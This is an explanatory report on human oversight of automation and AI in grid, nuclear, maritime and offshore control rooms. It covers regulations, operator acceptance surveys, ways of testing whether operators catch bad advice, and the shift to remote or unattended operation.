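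These standards let automated systems make some decisions. TOP-001 requires an assessment of the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes, but software can carry it out, and other NERC standards require automatic load shedding. Certification does not require an operator to check a tool's advice independently, so a certified operator who accepted every recommendation without reading it could still meet the staffing rule.

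Regulators can fine companies more than a million dollars per day for each violation of the standards. An operator can lose their certificate or job, but the company bears the main legal liability.

### Guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance for the companies that own critical infrastructure. Operational technology means the computers and networks that control physical equipment.

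The agencies want these companies to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it, make clear who is accountable for it, and build in oversight and ways for it to fail safely. They recommend keeping a person in the loop, and they leave people responsible for safety. They also advise that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology.

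The guidance covers some systems that the EU's draft guidelines would exempt, because it does not depend on a legal definition of a safety component. But a company still has to decide which actions need approval and how to find out whether its operators can judge them. Because the guidance is voluntary, ignoring it is not an offence, though a court might still treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

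### Licensed operators in US nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for power reactors are the strictest about requiring a person to be present. Under section 50.54 of its regulations, only a licensed operator may manipulate the controls, meaning the equipment that directly affects the nuclear reaction or the reactor's power. While the reactor is operating, a licensed operator must always be at the controls, and a senior operator must also be in the control room. Regulators would have to decide what "at the controls" means for a reactor run remotely.

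The licence belongs to the individual, so the regulator can take action against an operator as well as the plant's owner. Operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their licence active. They must also take an operating test every year and have a medical examination every two years. These requirements address the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge.

Operators also have authority in an emergency. The plant may depart from its licence conditions if this is immediately necessary to protect the public and no adequate permitted action is apparent, but at least one senior operator must approve the departure first.

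But the rules don't require a person to make every decision. Besides the automatic shutdown, some reactors have automatic systems that move the control rods. A plant could also meet its staffing requirements even if a future AI adviser determined most of what an operator does.

### Do oversight rules give false reassurance?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people can't. He argues that the policies therefore make faulty or controversial systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift blame to the person overseeing the system when something goes wrong.

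Elish describes how blame shifts to people after an accident. Green adds that the promise of a human check may help a bad system get approved. The EU's 2026 draft guidelines show how this could happen on a grid, because they cite the operator's role as a reason to exempt a tool from the high-risk rules. They do not show that any grid company has adopted a bad tool as a result.

It is also uncertain how well Green's argument applies to control rooms. He studied government algorithms, such as those that help officials make decisions about individual people. An official may never learn whether such a decision was right, but a grid operator can test a switching plan in contingency analysis and usually sees its effects within minutes. Grid operators also have years of specialised training. These are good reasons to expect better oversight, but TenneT's user test can't confirm it because the test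 included no bad advice.

Green still held this view in February 2025. In *Green*, Hindi (2025) quotes him as saying that human reviewers often have many cases to review and little time. Grid operators face the same problem when several lines overload at once.

One reply is to keep requiring human oversight but make companies prove that it works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that operators have attended a course, but not that they can recognise a bad recommendation.

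A useful test might need only a few dozen errors. Suppose a regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that operators catch at least 90 per cent of a certain type of error. A test with 29 errors is enough if they catch them all, because operators who catch only 90 per cent would catch all 29 less than 5 per cent of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). A test that allows one miss needs 46 errors. If the software makes one error in 500 recommendations, 29 errors would take about 14,500 recommendations to appear in normal use, so the company would have to plant them in a simulator. The test would also have to include correct advice, since operators could otherwise pass by rejecting everything. It would still provide little evidence about errors that nobody had thought to include.

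Green proposes institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it, provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and put its case through public review. For a grid company, the equivalent would be to show its regulator test results before a tool goes live. If operators failed the test, the company could still use the tool for actions that would be safe with nobody checking them.

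## What operators accept, and how it has been measured

A decision-support tool can pass every regulatory test and still go unused because operators don't want it. Few researchers have asked operators what they would accept, and those who have mostly recorded opinions instead of watching what operators do.

### Acceptance, trust, reliance and usability

Acceptance is the willingness to have and use a system. Trust is the belief that it will do its job, and reliance is acting on its output. Usability is how easily and successfully people can do their work with it.

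A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. An operator may find a tool easy to use and believe its results, yet not want it because it takes over the most interesting part of the job. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people may also have to rely on a system they don't trust much. An operator with ten minutes left to relieve an overloaded line may follow a doubtful recommendation because there is no time to work out another.

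| | What a questionnaire can show | What would be better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Whether operators say they would like to have the system | How often they use it when they are free not to |
| Trust | How reliable they believe it is | Their belief compared with the system's record of errors |
| Reliance | How often they think they follow its advice | A log of each recommendation and what the operator did |
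| Usability | How easy it felt to use | The time they took and the mistakes they made |

Use is a sign of acceptance only if operators have a choice. Some operators at the ENEOS plant were unsure whether they were allowed to stop the AI controller, so even if it ran without interruption, that would be weak evidence that they wanted it.

Records of how often operators follow a tool's advice can also be misleading. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and two operators each follow 90. The first rejects all 10 errors, while the second follows them and rejects 10 correct recommendations. Their reliance rates are the same, but only the first operator made the grid safer. Researchers call the ability to tell good advice from bad and act accordingly "appropriate reliance".

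Raees and Papangelis sifted 729 search results and found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. The participants in 20 of them were novices. Interventions intended to help people, such as explanations, improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Very little of this research concerns experts like grid operators, and it offers no dependable way to improve their judgement of a tool.

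### A survey of 155 control room operators

The largest survey comes from Germany. Flegel, Wessel and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomy and Safety*, invited 112 fire and rescue services, 263 energy and water companies and nine associations of ships' officers to take part online. They received 155 usable responses: 106 from emergency services, 20 from utilities and 29 from maritime traffic. Respondents had worked in their field for almost 15 years on average.

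Each respondent read about eight ways a digital assistant could help in a control room. They rated each one from 1 to 6 on whether it would improve safety, whether it would maintain their autonomy and whether they would like to have it. Half of the respondents saw some statements in reversed form, to counter the tendency of some people to agree with everything.

The survey also measured affinity for technology interaction, a person's tendency to engage actively with technical systems. It used nine statements, such as "I like testing the functions of new technical systems." The average was 4.66 out of 6, compared with 3.61 in a sample of the German population. Emergency operators scored 4.84 and utility operators scored 4.77. Maritime operators scored 3.91, which was not significantly different from the general population.

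The table shows how strongly the wish to have each system correlated with the other ratings. The percentages are the squared correlations, or shared variance, which is the proportion of the variation in one rating that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for.

| The assistant notices… | Wish and preserved autonomy | Wish and added safety | Wish and affinity for technology |
|---|---|---|---|
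| tasks mentioned in operators' conversations, and carries them out | .55 (30%) | .23 (5%) | .27 (7%) |
| that an operator is on the phone, and shows messages silently | .63 (40%) | .30 (9%) | .42 (18%) |
| an unusual situation, and offers to log all activity | .52 (27%) | .38 (14%) | .24 (6%) |
| a team briefing, and offers to hold back minor messages | .42 (18%) | .37 (14%) | .23 (5%) |
| that an operator has left the desk, and shows messages where they are | .57 (32%) | .39 (15%) | .21 (4%) |
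| whether an operator is eating and drinking, and tells them to if necessary | .51 (26%) | .39 (15%) | .12 (1%) |
| stress from an operator's breathing, and passes tasks to colleagues | .40 (16%) | .34 (12%) | .19 (4%) |
| that an operator needs exercise, and recommends some | .55 (30%) | .27 (7%) | .21 (4%) |

In every scenario, how much operators wanted the system was more closely related to whether they thought it preserved their autonomy than to whether they thought it added safety. The difference is large for silent messages, but for team briefings and stress monitoring it is too small to support a conclusion with 155 respondents. Even the strongest relationship explains only 40 per cent of the variation in how much operators wanted the system.

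The ratings of autonomy and safety also overlap, because people who thought a system preserved their autonomy tended to think it made work safer. A partial correlation allows for this. If *r* is the correlation between two ratings, and *w*, *a* and *s* stand for wish, autonomy and safety, the relationship between wish and autonomy with safety held constant is

(*r*ₐw − *r*ₛw · *r*ₐₛ) / √[(1 − *r*ₛw²)(1 − *r*ₐₛ²)].

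Autonomy and safety overlapped most for the reminder to eat and drink, where they correlated at .42. Controlling for safety reduces the correlation between wish and autonomy from .51 to .41, and controlling for autonomy reduces the correlation between wish and safety from .39 to .23. The overlap therefore accounts for only part of the correlation between wish and autonomy.

Flegel and colleagues suggest that operators may value autonomy because they need to act freely in exceptional circumstances. Operators may also value it as a general human need, whatever its effect on safety. Those who want freedom for emergencies might accept a system that restricts routine work, as long as they can override it when something unusual happens, but those who value autonomy for its own sake would probably object to the routine restrictions too.

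### What the survey can't show

The figures are correlations, so they don't establish that preserving autonomy makes operators want a system. Someone who likes the idea of silent messages may judge them less intrusive for that reason. The respondents also chose to take part in an online survey about technology, which probably attracted people who like it, and 97 per cent of them were men. Flegel and colleagues think the gender balance roughly reflects the occupation, but they accept that the answers may be a best case.

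The survey pools operators from three different jobs. Maritime operators had less affinity for technology than the others and were also much more reluctant to use the proposed systems. Pooling the groups would therefore produce some correlation between affinity for technology and wanting the systems, even if the two were unrelated within each group. In some scenarios, no maritime operator wanted the system. Maritime operators also rejected stress monitoring and automatic execution of tasks, even though they rated the effect of these functions on safety higher.

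Only 20 respondents worked for utilities, some of which supply water. With so few people, even a correlation of .55 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about .14 to .80. The assistant that recommended physical exercise was the most likely to appeal to this group.

None of the survey's eight scenarios involved grid switching. The closest was an assistant that carries out tasks it picks up from operators' conversations, but respondents did not know whether the task was opening a circuit breaker or sending an email. A later review cites the survey for the claim that utility operators want supervision of large automatic changes, which may be true, but Flegel and colleagues did not ask about it.

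Flegel and colleagues cautiously conclude that operators' attitudes to technology are not a striking reason why new kinds of systems have rarely reached control rooms. Cost, regulation or cybersecurity alone could keep out a system that operators would welcome.

### Fifteen Nordic grid operators

The best survey on automation of the grid itself is much smaller. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators, who regarded automation as essential but worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, gives more detailed answers from 15 operators at Nordic TSOs. They appear to be the same people, so the two works are best treated as one survey.

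The respondents balanced supply and demand, switched lines, analysed the security of the grid or supervised the shift. Converted from percentages into numbers of people, their answers were:

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools with more automation will become increasingly common | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| They will make my tasks more efficient | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| My tasks will change as they arrive | 11 | 4 | 0 |
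| I am optimistic about their introduction | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| My current tools improve my job performance | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| I am satisfied with my current tools | 4 | 2 | 9 |

More of these operators were optimistic about future automation than were satisfied with the tools they already had. One reason they gave for wanting automation was the electricity market's change from hourly to 15-minute periods. A respondent who balances the grid wrote that operators cannot repeat every 15 minutes what they now do by hand. An analyst wanted less human oversight of a routine task, preferring to calculate numbers once and trust the process rather than have operators double-check them.

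Respondents complained that companies had put their existing tools into use before testing them fully, provided little training for some of them, and given the people who would use them little say in the design. They also complained of having too many tools. One wrote that operators get frustrated when a complicated system gives wrong answers or stops working just when they rely on it, and thought higher reliability would make more automation acceptable.

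Some of the doubts would remain even with better software. An analyst wondered whether operators would stay practiced in their manual fallback procedures. Another respondent noted that operators learn to find bugs and understand algorithms from working with automation, but was not convinced that they wanted to learn these skills.

The survey contains less evidence about switching than about other work. The switching engineers reported no change in their tasks over the past five years, and most of the comments are about balancing, calculations and alarms. An operator who welcomes automatic balancing may still want to approve every change to the network's layout.

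Even in a random sample, nine optimists out of fifteen would suggest only that between about 36 and 80 per cent of all Nordic operators were optimistic. This sample was not random, because a contact at each company passed the questionnaire on, and some contacts never replied. Svensson could not find out how many operators received it. Some respondents may also have been careful about what they wrote because the survey reached them through their employer.

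### How TenneT's operators rated GridOptions

The operators in both surveys were mostly judging systems in general or systems they had only imagined. Viebahn and colleagues tested GridOptions, a tool that operators at TenneT already had. The test took place in the control room with all eight senior operators who use the tool.

| Measure | Operators | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at set tasks | 8 | 90 |
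| Trust | 8 | 69.2 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0 |
| Consistency between operators | 3 | 99.3 |

The set tasks had 11 steps, and no operator failed any of them. Four operators completed every step without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often.

Three of the eight then worked freely through some broader tasks and answered questionnaires on usability and workload. Viebahn and colleagues chose two of them because they did very well in the earlier session, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the results, and added one weaker performer as a check. The usability score therefore mostly reflects people who already handled the tool well. Even they gave lower marks, between 3 and 4 out of 5, for how well it was integrated.

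A workload score of zero means that the three operators gave every kind of strain the lowest possible rating. This is encouraging for a test without an emergency, but no later version of GridOptions could score better. The score also can't show how demanding the tool would be when several lines are overloaded.

The trust score is harder to interpret because the questionnaire combined trust with acceptance, covering confidence in AI tools, familiarity with them and willingness to use them every day. The operators had little experience of AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but they were positive about what AI could do for their work. They disagreed about how much transparency they needed.

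Whether a trust score of 69 is too low or too high depends on how often GridOptions is wrong, and the test included no poor advice. The score therefore does not show that operators should trust the tool more. The study measures usability well and trust roughly, but it hardly measures reliance, because Viebahn and colleagues did not report how often operators adopt the tool's plans on ordinary shifts. Several of the people who ran the study are from TenneT, and operators may rate a tool more favourably when a colleague is asking.

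### What an override adds

Flegel and colleagues found that operators wanted systems that preserved their autonomy, which suggests that a grid company could make automation more acceptable by letting operators override it. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) supports this idea with an experiment outside control rooms, in which human oversight increased people's use of automated advice. However, oversight may also have made the resulting decisions less accurate, and people tended to make smaller corrections when the advice contained larger errors.

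The people in that experiment were more willing to use the system when they had some control, but they were not an effective safeguard against its serious errors. Expert operators with good information might do better, but a company that adds an override to make its operators comfortable should test whether they use it at the right times before counting it as a safety measure.

Households face a similar question when a grid company asks to control their car charger or heat pump remotely. In interviews with 21 householders about possible future arrangements, people who only consumed electricity liked arrangements that took little effort, including control by the distribution system operator (DSO), while people who also generated their own objected to the dependence and outside control. An override lets householders who have signed a contract still refuse control on a particular evening, but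 their consent is ongoing only if they know when the company is acting and can refuse without a penalty. Householders who do nothing may be content or may not have noticed, and the same ambiguity arises when an operator has ten seconds to veto a switching action and does nothing. An operator needs a reason for a veto that the people connected to the grid could accept, whereas a householder can refuse just because the house is cold, since mainly their own comfort is at stake.

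### Why operators might hold back

When operators do resist automation, at least four explanations are possible besides conservatism, which engineers and managers can easily blame. More than one could apply in the same control room.

One obstacle to acceptance is a clash between occupational cultures. In *Occupational cultures as a challenge to technological innovation*, von Meier (1999) drew mainly on a case study of companies trying to automate electricity distribution. She found that operators and engineers use different mental models of the same technology, each suited to their own work. For example, an engineer might see a remotely controlled switch as a way to restore power faster, while an operator might first want to know how to tell that the switch has really opened, because a repair crew's lives may depend on it. Her companion article, *Running in the other team's shoes* (1999),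 adds that innovations often fail because of conflict and a lack of acceptance within the organisation, even when the equipment has no defect.

Operators may also be wary because earlier tools served them badly. The Nordic complaints are the most direct evidence of this, but such complaints are not new. In 2017, a German research project asked 40 grid operators, most with more than five years' experience, to rate their control room software. They saw the most room for improvement in how easy it was to learn, how far they could customize it, how clearly it showed their options and how well it handled mistakes. They were rating ordinary software, so their answers do not show what they thought of automation, though repeated trouble with software would give them reason to doubt promises about new systems.

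The surveys of grid operators contain almost no evidence that they fear losing their jobs, a concern that came up in the debate over driverless trains in Washington. Two of the shift supervisors in Svensson's survey expected the control room to gain positions as the grid became more complex. However, Svensson did not ask directly about job losses, and people may hesitate to mention the subject in a survey sent through their employer.

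The remaining explanation is that operators are right about the risk. The participant in the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory pilot had good reason to avoid a tool that too readily recommended cutting off customers. A company that treated his reluctance as a training problem would have been pushing him to follow bad advice.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Asking operators why they are reluctant to accept automation is a start, but an operator who fears for their job may cite reliability instead because it sounds more professional. Changing one factor at a time and seeing whether reluctance falls would give better evidence.

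| Explanation | What should reduce reluctance | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Clash of cultures | Operators and engineers design and test the tool together | Engineers who work shifts object to the same features |
| Poor past tools | Months of reliable service | Control rooms with good and bad past tools are equally wary of the same new one |
| Fear for jobs | A binding guarantee of staffing levels | The guarantee makes no difference |
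| Sound judgement about risk | Fixing the particular faults that operators object to | Operators reject good plans as often as dangerous ones |

Sound judgement and experience of poor tools are the hardest to separate, because past failures are a reason to expect more. The recommendations that operators reject should show the difference. Operators who judge risk well should reject the dangerous plans and accept most of the safe ones from the beginning, while those who are wary because of past tools will also reject many safe plans, at least until the new tool has proved reliable.

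Grid companies could already test whether operators' refusals are justified, using cases such as the grid arrangements that operators refused in the study by Westerbeck and colleagues. Engineers could run a full security analysis on the refused arrangements and on a similar number that operators accepted. If most of the refused arrangements would have left the grid insecure, the operators were probably right. If both groups do equally well, the objections may come from unfamiliarity or from facts the model leaves out, and the engineers would need to ask the operators why they objected.

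To measure how a job guarantee or a better-tested tool affects acceptance, a company would ideally compare groups of operators chosen at random. This is difficult because control rooms have few operators. Suppose 60 per cent of operators would normally agree to use a tool, and a company wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 80 per cent. It would need about 80 operators in each group, or 160 in total, which is 20 times the number who use GridOptions at TenneT.

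Several TSOs could pool their operators and introduce the same tool at different times, in random order. They could also record many decisions by each operator before and after a change, which would require fewer people. The log would need to include the advice, the operator's choice and a later check of whether the advice was sound, because higher acceptance is an improvement only if operators still reject bad advice.

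## Removing the control room

Surveys of operators have mostly covered new tools for existing control rooms. But some companies are moving the control room far from the process or taking people away from the site. Each change removes something different, so an operator could welcome one and refuse the other.

### What a control room is

In 2005, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study how people and machines work together, defined control rooms as locations "designed for an entity to be in control of a process". The entity can be a team, or a team and its software, and the location need not be near the process. A ship's bridge fits this definition, as does a room hundreds of kilometres from the power lines its operators switch.

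Operators would lose both a space and a place, as Koskinen and Norros use those terms in *Expanding control room*, a 2010 report from the Finnish research centre VTT. Walls, desks and screens make a space. It becomes a place once the people who work there share habits, norms and an understanding of what is going on. Designers can encourage this, but it develops only through use. Koskinen and Norros hypothesise three signs that it has happened: operators understand the situation, feel able to act on it, and sense that the process is really running and responds to them.

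Digital control rooms have already lost some of the advantages of older ones. In older rooms, operators worked at panels along the walls, where colleagues could see what they were doing. When everyone uses a keyboard and mouse, all actions look alike. Each screen also shows only a small part of the process, so operators can feel that they are watching it through a keyhole. It is therefore fairer to compare a remote centre with today's digital room than with the old panels.

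| Change | What remains | What goes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving control to a distant centre | A room with operators at desks | Direct sight and sound of the site | Remote airport towers |
| Replacing fixed workstations with mobile, wearable or virtual ones | The operators, and usually the room | The need to sit at one desk | Mostly prototypes |
| Leaving the site unattended | Operators somewhere else | People who can inspect and repair things on the spot | Electricity substations, some offshore platforms |
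| Having no operator | The automatic system | Anyone who could intervene | Single functions, such as a protection relay |

Companies often combine these changes. For instance, an offshore platform without a crew needs a control centre on land. But a company can also move the control room to land and keep a maintenance crew on the platform.

### Moving control to a distant centre

Grid companies moved control away from individual sites long ago, so National Grid's operators can control hundreds of substations from one room. Doing the same at airports is more demanding, because tower controllers have traditionally relied on looking out of the window. In a remote tower, cameras on a mast send a panorama of the airfield to a wall of screens elsewhere, and controllers speak to pilots by radio as before.

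In 2015, Örnsköldsvik in Sweden became the first airport to be controlled from a remote tower, with controllers in the town of Sundsvall. London City Airport followed in 2021. Its controllers sit in Hampshire, over 100 kilometres away, and receive live video and sound from the airfield. Unlike a window, their screens can label each aircraft and enlarge the view of the runway. But the airport depends on its data links, and controllers need a procedure for when the video fails while aircraft are approaching.

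Controllers' organisations have not opposed remote towers outright, but IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, has objected to requiring one controller to serve several airports from them at the same time. The European aviation regulator, EASA, is more permissive, and its guidance covers both single and multiple airports. In the US, a remote tower at Leesburg, Virginia, closed in 2023 after several years of trials without completing certification.

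For *Navigating the Future Control Room*, Svensson, Osvalder and Borell (2024) interviewed 16 Nordic specialists about the future of nuclear and grid control rooms. Seven had worked as operators, including all three from TSOs. Eight of the 16 thought more automation would probably lead to centralised control. They reasoned that if operators rarely have to make a decision, a company can send the difficult decisions to a centre staffed by experts.

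Five interviewees imagined one centre controlling several kinds of power station, such as nuclear, hydropower and coal. One speculated that highly automated power companies might sell control of their plants to the grid owner, who would then run all generation. This would end the current separation between companies that produce power and those that transmit it, so the obstacles would not be only technical.

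The interviewees predicted centralisation but did not necessarily want it. Several worried about how operators in such a centre would learn the process. Most nuclear operators start as technicians in the plant and later move to the control room, so they know what the equipment looks like and how it behaves. People who join a distant centre directly would not have this experience. They would also supervise too many different processes to know each one thoroughly, and might end up monitoring the computer system instead of the plant.

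Grid operators already depend on others for direct observation. Svensson cites earlier research that describes field crews as the operators' eyes and ears, and warns that automation could reduce the information they send back. A company that centralises control and also cuts its field crews loses two sources of knowledge, although its records may show only the change to the control room.

### One captain for several ships

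A remote operation centre for ships is a room on land from which operators supervise vessels that have a small crew or none. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) lists different kinds of control. Under strategic control, an operator gives instructions to a whole fleet. Under tactical control, the operator influences the short-term decisions of one ship's automation, and under direct control, the operator runs the ship's functions remotely. When something goes wrong, an operator may have to move from strategic to direct control within minutes.

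Porathe (2023) examines this handover in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*. An officer on the bridge who has been following events may be able to take over within seconds, but an operator on land may have been busy with another ship and will probably need minutes. Porathe asks whether designers should plan for "six seconds or six minutes" and answers that it depends on the situation and how closely the operator has been following it.

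He proposes giving each operator a readiness level that indicates how long a response could take, so that the ship can signal for help early enough. The centre would also schedule work so that an operator supervises fewer ships in busy waters and perhaps only one while it is mooring. An earlier European project, MUNIN, envisaged one operator for six ships on the open ocean.

The number of ships matters because two of them may need help at once. Suppose each ship needs its operator for a share *p* of the time, at random moments. When one of *n* ships calls, the probability that the operator is already dealing with another is about

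1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

If each ship needs ten minutes of attention in every ten hours, an operator with six ships will already be busy when about 8 per cent of calls arrive. With ten ships, this rises to 14 per cent. In a storm, each ship might need ten minutes in every hour, and the figures rise to 60 and 81 per cent. The formula leaves out queues, which would make the delays worse. A centre that sets its staffing by average conditions will therefore be short of operators in storms, when ships need more attention.

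Because operators may respond late, Porathe argues that the automation must never shut off and leave an unprepared operator in control of the ship. His proposed alarm screen shows the situation, the time left before the ship acts by itself, its planned action and the alternatives. If nobody answers, or the radio link fails, the ship carries out its own plan. The operator is then on the loop but has limited time to intervene, so the safety of the arrangement depends on the ship's fallback plan.

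A distant operator also lacks sensations that a crew would use. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remotely controlled road vehicles, draws on work by Kari and Steinert, who identified missing physical sensations, missing sound and delay in the link as problems for remote ship operators. Microphones can restore some of the sound, as at London City, but an operator at a desk will not feel a change in the engine's vibration.

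Some centres already exist, including one in Horten, Norway, that serves the vessel *Yara Birkeland* and two ferries belonging to the company Asko that cross the Oslo Fjord. When Porathe wrote, the ferries still had a bridge crew on board, so the centre had not yet had to manage without one. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a small test of the handover, in which five experts played a captain on land responsible for ten ferries and took control of a real research vessel during a sea trial. The researchers asked them about awareness, workload, trust and the clarity of the interface. A test with five people can find faults in a screen design, but it is too small to establish how many ships one person can safely supervise.

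*Future Proofed?*, a survey published in 2018 by an international group of unions, covered almost 900 maritime professionals. More than four in five considered unmanned, remotely controlled ships a threat to safety at sea, although most also thought that automation could make shipping safer. But the respondents were the unions' own members, whose jobs were at stake, and few could have had any experience of a remote control centre.

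Regulators have been more concerned with whether an autonomous ship has a captain than with where the captain is. Working groups at the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, have agreed that every autonomous ship needs a human master, who may not have to be on board.

### Small reactors run from elsewhere

Ten of Svensson and colleagues' interviewees discussed small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories and install in groups. These interviewees expected a single operator to supervise several reactors from a shared control room, and some asked how many reactors one person could handle during a disturbance. US regulators have already accepted a plan in which three licensed operators run up to twelve reactors made by NuScale. That control room is at the plant, so the plan reduces the number of operators per reactor but keeps them on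 site.

Some developers of even smaller reactors, intended for places such as mines and military bases, want to supervise them from a distant centre. In the United States, this conflicts with the ordinary staffing rules for power reactors, which require a licensed operator at the controls. In 2020, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff listed remote operation among the policy questions raised by very small reactors.

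The handover should be easier for such a reactor than for a ship in traffic. Many designs use passive safety systems, which cool the fuel by gravity or the natural circulation of a fluid, so a safe shutdown does not require a quick human response. Advocates of automation told Svensson and colleagues that advanced safety systems would give operators more time to assess a situation. If they are right, an operator who needs ten minutes to understand an alarm may still respond in time.

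An intruder might also use a remote link. The interviewees regarded cybersecurity as the biggest challenge for digital control of both nuclear plants and the grid. A company could use a link that carries measurements out of the plant but no commands in. Operators could then watch from anywhere, but somebody would have to be on site to restart the reactor or change its power. To avoid the expense of on-site staff, the company would have to let commands in and show that it can protect them.

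### Working without a fixed desk

A company can also keep its operators in the control room but free them from their workstations. In *Towards Control Rooms as Human-Centered Pervasive Computing Environments*, Flegel, Poehler and colleagues describe a room where operators wear or carry some of their equipment. A wearable computer estimates each operator's workload and stress. If one operator is overloaded, the system passes a new task to a colleague. If someone is away from their desk, it delivers urgent messages on a nearby screen or as a sound. The researchers want these devices to complement the existing room rather than replace it.

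*Towards a Pattern Language for Scalable Interaction Design in Control Rooms* (Flegel, Pöhler and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that an operator who goes to make coffee can no longer see the alarms properly. Some control rooms have put another fixed screen in the kitchen.

For the first of these works, the researchers interviewed nine people about the idea. Three had been ships' captains, two worked in fire and rescue control centres, and four were researchers. None worked in a grid control room. One captain gave a convincing example of how a portable display could help. The person guiding a large ship into dock stands at its side, away from the main monitors, and would benefit from seeing distances, wind and speed there.

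The head of a fire and rescue centre liked the idea of distributing tasks according to workload, because overloaded operators often do not realise that they need help, and neither does the manager behind them. An operator from the same field thought staff could also use the workload measurements to show their superiors that the whole team was regularly under stress and that the centre needed another person.

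The interviewees' objections were mainly about surveillance and security. Most disliked cameras that looked like ordinary security cameras, because operators would suspect that the recordings went to the personnel department. One thought a less noticeable camera might be easier to accept, while another wanted cameras in plain sight and a clear account of how the data was used. Hiding a camera might reduce complaints at first, but operators who later discovered it would have good reason to distrust the company. Another warned that every additional wireless device gives attackers another way in.

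These interviews are about one imagined system and cannot show how operators would behave with it. The interviewees knew of hardly any wearable or mobile devices in control rooms at the time, apart from a tablet that ships' pilots carry. Experiments with other replacements for the desk are also at an early stage. At VTT, six people tried a touch-sensitive table with large three-dimensional displays. They found it easy to move around a virtual building, but had trouble with precise operations and sometimes moved the wrong object, partly because the table gave no tactile feedback. On a grid, a similar mistake could open the wrong circuit breaker.

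### Leaving the site unattended

Substations show that a site can run without permanent staff if its equipment is reliable and repair crews can reach it. An offshore oil and gas platform is harder to leave unstaffed because it is far from help and contains large quantities of flammable material, although these hazards are also the reason for wanting to remove the staff.

The company Aker BP is building three platforms at Yggdrasil, a group of fields more than 150 kilometres off the Norwegian coast, and plans to run them from shore from the start. It plans to begin production in 2027. Operators will run all three platforms from a control room in Stavanger, according to an article in POWER by Gerhard Koch, a vice president at the supplier Siemens Energy. Two platforms will normally have nobody on board, and Aker BP hopes to leave the third, Hugin A, unattended for periods.

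Starting such a platform is complicated because pumps and compressors have to come on in the right order while well pressures vary from day to day. A mistake can mean losing up to a week's production or flying technicians out by helicopter. The partners want an operator to eventually be able to start the field with one button. But Koch writes that industrial AI should leave final authority with human operators and that fully autonomous facilities are a long-term vision.

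Yggdrasil therefore removes people from the process and keeps the control room. Its operators will still have colleagues beside them but will not be able to send someone down the corridor to look at a leaking valve. Cameras and robots can do some of that work, as long as the designers expected the problem and put a camera in the right place.

It is too early to say how well this works, because the field has not started production. The description also comes from a company that supplies the field's control equipment. The only person at Aker BP whom Koch quotes is a vice president, who says that "the future is autonomous". The article does not include the views of the operators who will run the field from Stavanger.

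### No operator at all

Many single functions already run without an operator, but none of the ships, platforms or grids described here runs entirely without one. People interviewed by Svensson and colleagues disagreed about whether a whole energy system could do so. A supplier's employee imagined production, trading and consumption joined in one fully autonomous system. Of the three people from TSOs, two were positive about automation because they needed better tools for a less predictable grid. The third was strongly opposed and could not imagine an AI managing such complex tasks.

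Svensson and colleagues observed that the people closest to control rooms were sceptical of full automation, perhaps because of the system's complexity or because they feared job losses. This is an impression rather than a measured difference between occupations, since the study included only three people from transmission system operators and they disagreed with one another.

The cruise ship *Viking Sky* shows what can happen when designers leave people out of even one decision. In March 2019, it was sailing in a storm off Norway with 1,373 people on board. The diesel generators that powered its propulsion motors were low on lubricating oil, which sloshed about as the ship moved. Protective devices shut the generators down to prevent damage, and at 13:58 the ship lost all power close to a rocky shore. It came within about a ship's length of running aground before the engineers restored power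 roughly half an hour later.

Porathe, writing before the investigators published their final report, argues that the automation should have let the crew postpone the shutdown. Sheltered water was only half an hour away, and saving an engine is pointless if the ship is wrecked. The devices were protecting the generators and had no information about the rocks. However, a generator without enough oil might have failed anyway, perhaps with a fire, so an override would have let the crew choose between two dangers but might not have got them to shelter.

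An operator in a remote centre could have pressed the override, if the ship had one, but could not have gone down to the engine room to restart the generators after the shutdown. For this failure, having engineers on board was therefore more valuable than having a captain in the loop.

### What researchers have asked operators

None of the studies described here asked operators outright whether they would accept the removal of their control room. The nearest evidence comes from questions about something else:

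| Study | People | Subject | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koskinen and Norros | 5 grid operators in Finland | What information they need | They discussed improvements to the room they had |
| Flegel and colleagues | 9 specialists, none from a grid | Wearable devices and sensors | The room would remain |
| Svensson and colleagues | 16 specialists, 7 with experience as operators | The future of control rooms | They predicted changes but did not vote on them |
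| *Foundation models on the bridge* | 5 experts | Taking control of a ship remotely | It tested an interface |

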